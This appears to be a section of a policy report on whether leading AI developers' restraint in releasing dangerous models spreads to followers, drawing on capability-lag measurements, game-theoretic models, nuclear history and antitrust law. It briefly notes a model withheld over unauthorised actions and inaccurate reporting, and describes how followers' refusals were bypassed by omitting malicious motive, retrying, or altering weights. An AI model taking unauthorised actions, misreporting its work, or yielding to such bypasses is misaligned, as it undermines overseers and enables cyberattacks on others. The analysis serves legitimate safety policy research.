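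The record probably understates how often followers hold back. We know about Leahy because he announced his plans before he changed his mind. A developer that quietly decided not to publish a model would leave no public record, and OpenAI never named most of the groups that told it they had replicated GPT-2.

The more recent cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because OpenAI's pauses, Astra's restriction and Meta's delay all followed the same attack on Hugging Face and so are not independent. Followers' models in 2026 also seem to have lacked the dangerous hacking skills that worried the leaders. The followers' releases show that leaders' caution about hacking did not spread to ordinary open models, but they don't show what a follower would do with a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview.

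A few cases are enough to show what is possible. Leahy's decision proves that a leader can persuade a follower to change a release decision. Stability AI and the Brown graduates prove that a leader's restraint does not always stop a follower with a comparable model. Neither result is a good guide to how a large company would behave, since Leahy was a student with no investors and no product to sell.

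In the table, "release" means that a leader withheld or limited a model, and "training" means that it delayed the development of one.

| Case | What the leader held back | What followers did | Did the leader cause it? | Did the leader change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019: Leahy | Release of the full model, over fake news and spam | Announced a copy after almost four months, then kept it private | Yes, mainly through direct conversation | No, it continued its staged release |
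| GPT-2, 2019: Gokaslan and Cohen | The same release | Published a full-size copy after six months | No restraint; OpenAI's refusal probably encouraged them | Published the full model eleven weeks later, as already planned |
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Release beyond selected testers, over faked and harmful images | Midjourney opened in three months; Stability AI published weights in under five | No restraint; unmet demand may have encouraged them | Ended the waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion, having already widened access |
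| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release, over hacking | Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June; Moonshot published K3's weights in July | No visible effect; both probably lacked comparable hacking skills | Sold a safeguarded version from June |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Release, suspended for about 18 days after a government restriction | Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month; use of Chinese models rose | No known effect on any release | Fable returned to the market |
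| OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026 | Training, for two weeks and later for 11 days; some larger runs for longer | Continued to release models | No visible effect | Resumed after security changes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Release of its strongest cyber functions | Meta disclosed the delay of a Muse model, then published Muse Spark Open in October | Possible for the delay, but Meta had other reasons | Planned to widen access gradually |
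| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release, over unauthorised actions and inaccurate reporting | Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro; Mistral launched Large 4 | No visible effect | Released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Training, for at least six weeks | Too early to observe | Unknown | Pretraining due to start in January |

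## How long a leader's restraint lasts and whether safeguards spread with capabilities

If no follower copies a leader's restraint, most of the benefit ends when a follower releases a model with the same dangerous capability. Estimates in 2026 of how far followers lag behind leaders range from about three to ten months. The estimates differ partly because testers chose different models, but the kind of test seems to matter more.

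### How testers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 its researchers found that the best open-weights models since January had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the average is more reliable than a lag based on one pair of models.

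The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school examinations, called item response theory. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI (2026) used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, on a scale where a model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were more than ten times as high. V4 Pro's ability was closest to that of GPT-5, a model about eight months older.

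The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from those needing only a general technical background to those needing ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

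AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not led in hacking even at release. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has only a few such networks, and a model may stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it is good at hacking.

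*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark, uses a simpler method on 17 benchmarks. It sets score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each threshold to when an open model does.

| Tester | What the tests covered | Follower's model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
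| CAISI | Five fields, with some private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | Best open models | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | Best open models | 8 to 10 months |

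The testers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its measure open models have since gained ground. But Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a slight widening since October 2025. The WeirdML researchers think the gap has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Open models may be catching up in hacking while falling behind in other areas.

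### Why a benchmark can mislead about dangerous skills

Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. V4 Pro looked about as capable as models two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about as capable as models eight months old on CAISI's tests. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

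A model can also be close to the frontier on a general index but much further behind on a dangerous skill. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But government testers found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking.

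All these lags also measure the age of the closed models that followers match today, whereas a leader that withholds a model needs to know when followers will match that one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already nine points higher, and nobody could yet say how long followers would need to reach it. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

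Kimi K3 gives an early indication of how far other developers lag behind the leader. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated in August) reports joint tests in which K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated intrusion of this kind. Moonshot released K3 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which puts the lag on this milestone at just over three months.

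K3 was much weaker than the best closed models at writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The lag behind April's leading models on this skill had already passed four months and was still growing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker here than on general benchmarks.

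The security company Irregular found a similar split between short and long tasks. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios, although it often got through the first stages. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on those scenarios. Closed models began to solve them in early 2026, and K3 solved some by the summer. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still found the best closed models clearly more reliable over long operations.

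Other features of the tests exaggerate the lag. AISI did not tune the open models for hacking, but a determined attacker could. The WeirdML researchers note that testers often protect private questions by running Chinese models through outside hosts, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores.

A cheap model also lets an attacker afford many failed attempts. A full run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. If each attempt succeeded independently one time in ten, as K3's did, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real networks are harder, since AISI's has no defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

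### Whether safeguards arrive with the capability

SaferAI, which also scored companies' published frameworks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that has both legitimate and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of the tests. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on capability, so in this comparison the capabilities had spread without the refusals.

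CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a government test published in July, found more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that testers wrote with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when they added publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It also resisted hijacking through planted emails and documents better than other open models did. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

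Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse some requests, but an attacker could avoid these refusals by leaving out the motive. SaferAI's and CAISI's results are compatible because many dangerous tasks look like ordinary security work. The limited refusals also let Hugging Face's staff use GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack.

Other followers' safeguards worked no better against hacking requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the simulated network. None of these tests involved altering the weights, which lets a user remove most refusals, so they show how easy misuse is for someone who only types requests.

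Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and in the company's own tests GLM-5.3 did better than Fable 5 at finding known ones.

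Z.ai's decision to hold back its model for two weeks is the best example from 2026 of a follower doing so over the same skill that worried the leaders. The arrangement closely resembles Anthropic's for Mythos Preview four months earlier, so Z.ai may well have copied it, though it could also have reached the same decision from its own test results. Two weeks is short, and any refusals Z.ai added in that time will protect the public only from people who do not bother to remove them.

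Leaders' safeguards fail too. Distillers got past Anthropic's customer checks, and OpenAI arguably broke its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Determined users can also find prompts that get around a hosted model's refusals. A leader can at least repair such failures after release, whereas a follower cannot once it has published its weights.

### Which actors a delay slows down

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a developer that withholds a model useful for both attack and defence while others look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival's release. State agencies and organised criminals have more of these options than a small company that maintains its own software, so withholding can delay the small company for longer.

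Commey assumes that each group's waiting time is exponential, which means that the chance of finding a substitute in the next week is always the same, however long the group has already searched. If the average wait is m months, the share of the group with a substitute after t months is

1 − e^(−t/m)

Suppose sophisticated attackers wait an average of four months for a substitute and ordinary defenders wait eight. After six months, 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, of the attackers have one, but only 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53%, of the defenders do. If the developer had released the model at the start, everyone would have it, so release would have added 22 percentage points of access for the attackers and 47 for the defenders. Release would have given the defenders a larger gain in useful capability if the model was more than 47% as useful to defenders as to attackers.

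The developer may still have reason to withhold the model, because opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, would gain almost the whole capability from a release. Suppose that a given amount of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated attackers. Release in the example is then worthwhile only if the combined harm from opportunistic misuse and the permanent loss of control over the weights is less than 0.25 (0.47 − 0.22), where 1 is the value of giving all the defenders access. Commey tried thousands of combinations of assumptions in a fuller version of the mathematical model, and each of the four release policies was best in some of them.

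The model also treats attackers' and defenders' waiting times as independent. A follower's open release breaks this assumption, because both groups can download the weights on the same day. The attackers' advantage therefore matters mainly before the release, when theft and distillation are the most likely routes to access.

### A head start for defenders

A leader can avoid much of this problem by giving defenders the model first. In Commey's model, this helps only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take D months on average, attackers take A months, and the developer waits τ months before the public release, the chance of this is

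[A / (A + D)] × [1 − e^(−τ(1/A + 1/D))]

If attackers need four months on average to find a substitute and the wait lasts four months, defenders who need two months on average to make repairs succeed 63% of the time, and those who need six months succeed 32% of the time. Faster repairs would help the slower defenders far more than a longer wait. Doubling the wait to eight months raises their chance only to 39%, because attackers often find a substitute first.

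*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a game with three players. A laboratory first commits to a release schedule. A defender and an attacker then race over a set of software flaws, one action per round, and the AI model each holds determines how likely its actions are to succeed. The defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw, or work it out from the published repair, and write an exploit.

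They find that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, and that raising both equally does not help. In a simplified version of the race, for example, the attacker must complete two steps and the defender three. If both complete steps at the same rate, the attacker finishes first 69% of the time, and making both ten times faster does not change this. If only the defender has the better model and works at twice the attacker's rate, the attacker's chance falls to 41%.

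In the full game, immediate public release gives both attacker and defender the new model, and an embargo leaves both with the old one, so neither policy creates a capability gap between them. Early access for defenders creates a gap in their favor. Landolt and colleagues find that this policy is best for both the defender and the laboratory, even after accounting for the cost of delaying sales.

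The game uses data on real vulnerabilities, but its capability rates come from an "LLM-Delphi panel". In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own; here, language models replaced the experts. The rates are therefore educated guesses by AI models, though early access remained the best choice across the range of estimates. Varying the estimates cannot correct for a mistake in the game's structure. In particular, an embargo in the game keeps the attacker at the old capability level, but in practice a follower may supply the new capability.

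Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. They also report that the time needed to turn a published repair into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Users who have not installed a repair are therefore more exposed once it is public, so a head start must last long enough for them to install it.

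### When restraint works without imitation

The table gives the share of organisations needing protection that have it when a follower's model arrives, based on the measured lags and illustrative repair times. It assumes that the leader gives all of these organisations early access on the first day, that no attacker has the skill until a follower releases a model that has it, and that the time each organisation takes to protect itself follows an exponential distribution.

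| Average time to deploy protection | Follower arrives after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| 6 months | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| 12 months | 28% | 44% | 57% |

If followers lag the leader by four months, the leader's restraint protects at least half of the organisations if they need less than about six months on average to update their systems. A browser maker that can update its users automatically may easily be fast enough, but a hospital with old equipment may still be exposed when a follower publishes the weights.

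A leader's restraint delays attacks by people who could not have found a substitute, even if defenders make no use of the extra time. In that case, it might prevent several months of such attacks, but it does not reduce the danger afterwards. The benefit lasts only if defenders repair systems faster than followers catch up, and if the people who maintain the vulnerable systems are among those given early access.

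A leader can also make matters worse by withholding a model from defenders while capable attackers steal or distil it. The risk is smaller when the leader gives many software maintainers early access, though each extra recipient is another place the model could leak from.

The interval helps much less against biological weapons, where defences can take years. If a defence took three years on average to deploy, only 11% of it would be in place after four months and 24% after ten. The eventual danger would then depend on whether followers withheld the capability too.

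## How followers that are firms differ from followers that are states

Powerful states have often stopped weaker ones from acquiring or using dangerous weapons, sometimes against their wishes. Leading AI developers would need similar influence to stop a follower's risky release. But a company has no army and competes with its followers for customers, so it can use only some of the states' methods.

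### Suez and the two-power world

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that leaders control their allies best when there are only two great powers. Before 1914 the great powers were roughly equal and depended heavily on their allies. Germany followed Austria-Hungary into a war over Serbia because it could not risk losing the alliance. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union were each so much stronger than their allies that losing one would have changed the balance of power only slightly. Each could therefore refuse to join an ally's military adventure and punish the ally for starting it.

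Waltz's case was the Suez crisis of 1956. In July, Egypt nationalised the company that ran the canal, and Britain and France secretly planned with Israel to take the canal by force. They attacked in the autumn without consulting Washington and hoped President Eisenhower would accept the result, but he refused. Investors were selling the British pound, and the US government kept Britain from borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until it agreed to leave Egypt. Britain accepted a ceasefire on the day of its main landing and withdrew its troops by Christmas. The IMF gave Britain access to about $1.3 billion a week after Britain announced the withdrawal.

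The pressure worked because Britain needed dollars quickly and had nowhere else to get them. The United States could manage without British help in Egypt.

France's leaders instead concluded from the same crisis that they could not rely on the United States, and they sped up work on a nuclear weapon, which France first tested in 1960. Badalassi and Gloriant describe how France then asserted its independence more and more strongly until it left NATO's integrated military command in March 1966. American pressure had made France back down during the crisis, but it also gave France a reason to become less vulnerable to such pressure. Chinese developers that now train on Huawei's chips have responded to American export controls in much the same way.

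### How the superpowers limited nuclear weapons

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gerzhoy argues that American protection alone was not enough to keep most American allies from acquiring nuclear weapons, although a common explanation is that it made the weapons unnecessary. An ally in a dangerous region can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it has reason to want both the protection and its own bomb. By his count, 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

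Gerzhoy tested his argument on West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The United States had stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, signed a treaty to defend the country and given West German forces physical access to American nuclear weapons. West German leaders still wanted nuclear weapons of their own. They gave up that goal only after Washington threatened to withdraw its protection and promised to maintain it if they complied. The threat worked because West Germany depended on American forces and could not replace them.

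Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found the history convincing but asked how much reassurance an ally needs. When President Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, West German leaders became interested in a bomb again, even though the troops stayed. Miller also asked why allies started nuclear programmes at all if they could expect this pressure. His answer for West Germany is that the United States did not earn a reputation for enforcing its policy until the 1970s.

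The superpowers could threaten their own allies, but they had to work together to stop nuclear weapons from spreading more widely. According to Scheinman (2021), alarm at China's first nuclear test in 1964 led the Johnson administration to seek a global treaty. A treaty also appealed to the Soviet Union because it would keep nuclear weapons from West Germany. Under the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

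Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, compare the superpowers to a cartel. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union had to collude to force some states to comply, but could do so only because most states complied voluntarily. They found support for this in data on how each superpower reacted when a state refused to join the Nonproliferation Treaty or broke it. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, similarly describes a mixture of threats and bribes.

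Scholars disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman emphasise disputes within each alliance, especially France's with NATO and China's with the Soviet Union. In a discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gave more weight to the Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to each superpower's ability by then to destroy the other. In both accounts, the superpowers cooperated because the further spread of nuclear weapons would have harmed them both.

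They cooperated for reasons other than one of them having set a good example. Scheinman asked whether the nuclear powers' steps towards disarmament had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and judged the record "largely inconclusive". His question is similar to the one about AI leaders' restraint, because both concern what followers do when a leader gives something up.

American pressure also had limits. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit the United States with coercing or persuading South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and West Germany to abandon their programmes. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built weapons anyway, and the United States settled for deals to keep those arsenals hidden. The United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan throughout the 1980s and imposed serious sanctions only after those forces had left. Waltz's argument predicts this failure, since a leader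 that needs a follower cannot easily threaten to abandon it.

### Why companies have less leverage

An AI leader can offer its followers little that resembles military protection. It can sell or refuse access to its models, but a follower can survive without them, whereas West Germany doubted that it could survive without American troops. Leaders also depend on some of their followers. The newsletter aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Both also supply leaders with computing, so a leader that threatened to cut off Amazon would be threatening an investor and a supplier.

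Firms can also change suppliers more easily than allied states can change protectors. Moonshot reportedly did so when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil. The AI industry has at least three leaders and several near-leaders, so it is closer to the world before 1914 than to the two-power world Waltz described.

New follower firms appear much faster than new nuclear powers. More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons since 1945, but only nine have them today. A weapons programme usually takes many years and needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track, whereas an AI start-up can begin with a model that someone else has published. Open weights have no close nuclear equivalent, because states keep the bombs they build, while a developer that publishes its weights lets anyone copy them.

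The harm also falls on different people. A state with a new bomb becomes a target, and West Germany's leaders had to weigh the danger to their own country, which would have been a battlefield in any nuclear war in Europe. When someone misuses an open model, the victims are mostly strangers to the developer, which may never face a lawsuit. Threats of shared disaster should therefore work less well on a company than on a government, unless the law makes the company pay for the harm.

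Companies have one advantage over states, which is that a higher authority can hold them to an agreement. No such authority exists for the United States and France, but courts and regulators can enforce an agreement between two American developers, and a legislature can impose the same limit on both. This advantage disappears when the developers are in countries that do not trust each other. Even within one country, the law forbids competitors from making some of the agreements that leaders might want.

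### What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification.

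An agreement to pause is, on its face, an agreement to supply less. Felstead (2026) analyses one such proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Under the proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and the other developers would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead writes mainly about pausing development, but a joint promise to delay finished products would restrict output even more plainly.

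The table sets out roughly how much legal risk different forms of cooperation carry in the United States.

| What the developers do | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Share technical information about cyberattacks | Low |
| Write a safety test that any developer may use | Usually low, but higher if they use it to shut out a rival |
| Each decide to pause without any agreement | Low |
| Each sign a separate contract with an auditor that can trigger pauses | Moderate |
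| Jointly refuse to supply a developer that lacks safeguards | High |
| Sign an agreement to pause training or delay releases | High |

Felstead points out that written commitments, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating make a pause effective but also legally dangerous. They help each company trust the others, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement.

A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would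 have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

The law is just as strict about joint action against a follower. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers refused to sell to shops that also stocked cheap copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the members could not organise a boycott even if the copying was wrong. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to cut off any developer that distilled their models, they would risk the same result. Each company can still refuse to sell on its own, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

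Companies can also use safety standards as a cover for excluding competitors. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The main maker of plastic pipes sued and won. *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that an AI company that helps set a capability threshold gains influence over when a competitor can release a model. It also cites an argument that Anthropic's consortium for Mythos Preview might be illegal, because members get a model nobody else can use.

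Private parties can bring antitrust cases against firms. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's other name) over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the complaint relies largely on replies rival executives posted on the day Amodei called for slower progress. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but say the alleged agreement unlawfully restricts competition.

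The case may well fail, since public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal, but it still gives followers a reason to keep quiet. xAI, a follower by measured capability, became a defendant after Elon Musk had done little more than write that Amodei was right. Small developers may feel this pressure most because, as Just Security observes, start-ups have fewer resources for legal reviews that distract from their main work.

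### The safe-harbour proposals of 2026

Until December 2024, American companies could consult official guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described some arrangements that regulators would not challenge. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines shortly before it left office. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a replacement, but they had not issued one by the summer.

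Several groups asked for a safe harbour, a defined set of activities that would not lead to prosecution. CEI, a free-market think tank, wanted one for cooperation on AI safety and security. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, proposed general ones for groups with a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for joint research. The three leaders together almost certainly exceed both limits, so these thresholds would mostly protect agreements among followers. ICLE also asked for favourable treatment of open safety standards, which would be more useful to a leader that wanted followers to adopt its tests.

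Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig 2026) describes a broader request from AI companies for protection for a coordinated slowdown. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who said that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller companies.

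Other officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department offered to meet any frontier laboratory that had a specific concern, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's Antitrust Division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement already allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

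Most of the antitrust specialists questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One respondent argued that major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep people safe, and that the government should regulate them in advance.

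Congress has considered a narrower bill, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* adds that lawmakers had included it in the annual defence bill. The bill would help leaders detect distillation together, but as reported it would not let them agree to hold back a model.

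An existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, helps a little more. It guarantees that courts will judge a joint research project under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government, it limits damages to the actual loss. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as only partial protection for an agreement to slow down.

Felstead prefers a law that orders developers to stop at specified capability levels, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone. Such a law would also bind American followers that had never joined an agreement, and common rules of this kind did far better than lone restraint in economic models. As Saxena (2026) describes it in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish plans, report incidents and accept outside review, but would not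 require them to stop.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Companies have sometimes disciplined each other within these legal limits. The strongest example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it presents them to the companies' chief executives in front of their peers.

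The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO through interviews and internal documents for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He took the title from the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. He concluded that INPO had made plants considerably safer. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

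Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but managers were able to ignore it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, showed that it would act. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

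Operators also faced financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the ratings when setting premiums. Because the law requires operators to share the cost of a large accident at any plant, one company's carelessness could directly cost all the others money. Each operator's share can exceed $150 million for each reactor it owns.

Rees had no comparison group, because every operator joined INPO. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to INPO. But Rees gives good reasons to think that INPO contributed. The conditions were a fixed group of companies, a shared liability, and a regulator that could close a plant.

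AI developers have only part of this. An accident with one company's model could lead to restrictions on all of them, which may explain why leaders reacted so strongly to the attack on Hugging Face. But new developers can enter freely, companies owe nothing when a competitor's model causes harm, and no agency had clear authority over open weights in 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which licenses and fines American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brokers must join it to do business with the public. An AI version with the same powers would be much closer to INPO than the White House Accord is.

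### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Four years later, the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. Members assessed themselves, and for more than a decade the association required no outside inspection and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

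Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the federal register of toxic releases. They compared several thousand American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each plant's emissions by toxicity and adjusting for its size and type of production. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse records had also been more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than to follow its rules.

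Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this difference in who joined. In one 2013 paper, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In another, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds.

A plausible explanation is that members followed the codes where safety also saved them money. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI followers behave the same way, they will probably copy a leader's protections against embarrassing failures, such as leaked customer data, more readily than its protections against biological misuse. In July 2026 government testers found this kind of pattern in GLM-5.2, which resisted hijacking fairly well but wrote exploits when the request stated no malicious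 purpose.

### Gene-synthesis suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because a customer could use their product to build a dangerous virus. These companies can compare each order with lists of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening costs money and annoys customers, so a company that does it may lose business to one that does not.

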